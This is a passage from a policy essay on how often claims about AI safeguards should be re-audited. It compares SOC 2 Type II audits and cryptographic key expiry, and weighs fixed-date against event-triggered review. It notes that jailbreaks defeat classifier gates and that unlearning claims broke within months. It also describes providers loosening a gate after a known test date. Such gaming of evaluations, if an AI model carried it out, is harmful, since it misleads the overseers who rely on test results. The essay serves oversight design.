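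| Google DeepMind (2025) | Repeated evaluations at intervals the company chooses | Yes: alert thresholds for capabilities, safety cases for safeguards | The company can test more often if progress is faster | Mainly internal review |

In September 2026 two companies promised something closer to continuous outside review. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators inside AI developers and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same.

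On 29 September both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force. Appointing an external auditor wouldn't fulfil the earlier pledges, because the auditor might never try to break a safeguard. To show that they have kept those pledges, the companies would have to say who the evaluators are, when the evaluators started, and whether the evaluators can see monitoring data and publish without permission.

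### Auditing a period instead of a date

Auditors already distinguish between a test on one date and a test over time. SOC 2, an American auditing standard for firms that look after other firms' data, has two types of report. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether a firm's controls are suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also checks whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. If a firm has a rule that departing employees lose their passwords, a Type I auditor examines the rule, and a Type II auditor also checks the accounts of a sample of people who left.

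A red-team test before launch resembles a Type I audit. A year of records on breaches, repairs and classifier updates would be suitable evidence for a Type II audit, which could detect that a provider tested its gate well and then reassigned the staff. The Illinois audit could become more like a Type II audit, since the auditor must examine internal controls every year.

The comparison fails in two ways. A SOC 2 auditor checks whether the firm followed its controls, but a new jailbreak can get past a provider's gate even if the provider carried out every step on time. Sampling also often misses rare failures. Suppose a provider updates its gate 250 times in a year and two of the updates leave a serious vulnerability. An auditor who examines 25 updates at random has an 81% chance of missing both.

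For an open-weight model, a Type II auditor could check only whether the developer kept watching for new attacks. That is useful, but it doesn't show how difficult an attack is now.

### Planned expiry in cryptography

Cryptographers retire a safeguard before they expect anyone to break it. In its *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020), the American standards institute NIST recommends that each secret key have a cryptoperiod, a fixed time after which its owner stops using it. For a private key that signs documents, this is between one and three years. NIST also retires whole algorithms. In 2019 it announced that people should stop encrypting new data with the Triple DES algorithm after 2023, though they may still use it to read old data.

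A removal claim could carry an expiry date in the same way, so users would know in advance when to stop relying on it. But the date would be far less reliable, because the safety margin is much smaller. Suppose that breaking a cipher takes 2¹¹² operations, an attacker's budget covers 2⁸⁰, and the cost of computing halves every 18 months. The cost must halve 32 times before the attacker can break the cipher, which takes 48 years. In the previous section's invented example, recovery cost eight times the attacker's budget, so three halvings were enough. If costs fell twice as fast as expected, the cipher would still last 24 years, but the removal claim would lapse after one year instead of two.

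Even in cryptography, a planned schedule doesn't protect against a new kind of attack. NIST was considering a method called SIKE for protection against quantum computers, and experts had studied it for years. In 2022 two researchers broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. Claims that knowledge has been removed from a model have been studied much less, so sudden breaks should be more common.

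Keys are also easier to replace. When a key expires, its owner makes a new one, and the old one protects nothing from then on. A developer can't do this with published weights, which are more like encrypted messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Changing the key later doesn't protect those messages either.

### Fixed dates or events

A fixed interval is easy to enforce because a regulator can see that a report is late without judging how serious a new attack is. Companies and outside testers can plan their staff and budgets around the date. A fixed interval also means someone rechecks the evidence even if nobody has noticed a problem.

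However, better attacks can appear between reviews. If one appears at a random time, the next review will be three months away on average under a six-monthly schedule, and six months away under a yearly one. Most early claims about unlearning and tamper resistance lasted only four to seven months before other researchers broke them, so a yearly review would often have come too late. For a gate, even six months is too long. In the previous section's example, an unmaintained gate had a 95% chance of an open breach by then.

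Much shorter intervals create other problems. Under the European code, 20 business days is a suitable length for most evaluations, so a full evaluation every month would leave almost no gap between evaluations. A company that knows the date can also prepare. It might tighten its gate's threshold for the week of the test, accept more wrongly blocked requests, and loosen the threshold afterwards. Testers could prevent this by testing on an unannounced day within each interval.

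Event-based review focuses effort on what has changed. A provider can respond on the day someone publishes a new jailbreak, and needn't repeat an expensive test when the old result still holds. But somebody has to notice the event and agree that it matters. Under the European code, the company is the first to judge whether its own claim has been "materially undermined", and it would lose by admitting it. Gradual changes can also escape notice. If seven small improvements each make an attack 10% cheaper, none of them may look material, but together they cut the cost by more than half.

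Srivastava's rule requires renewal on a set date or after a listed change, whichever comes first, which combines the advantages of both. The date should apply even if the model hasn't changed, so the exemption in the European code is wrong for removal claims. For a filtered open-weight model, the computing for a repeat attack every six months would be cheap, since most of the attacks researchers have priced so far cost less than $100. Finding and adapting the best current methods is more expensive because it takes skilled work. Without that work, the retest would measure only how much cheaper last year's attack has become.

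A classifier gate needs a different schedule because its provider may change it every week. The provider has to test each new version anyway, so an annual audit is most useful for checking the provider's records of breaches and repairs.
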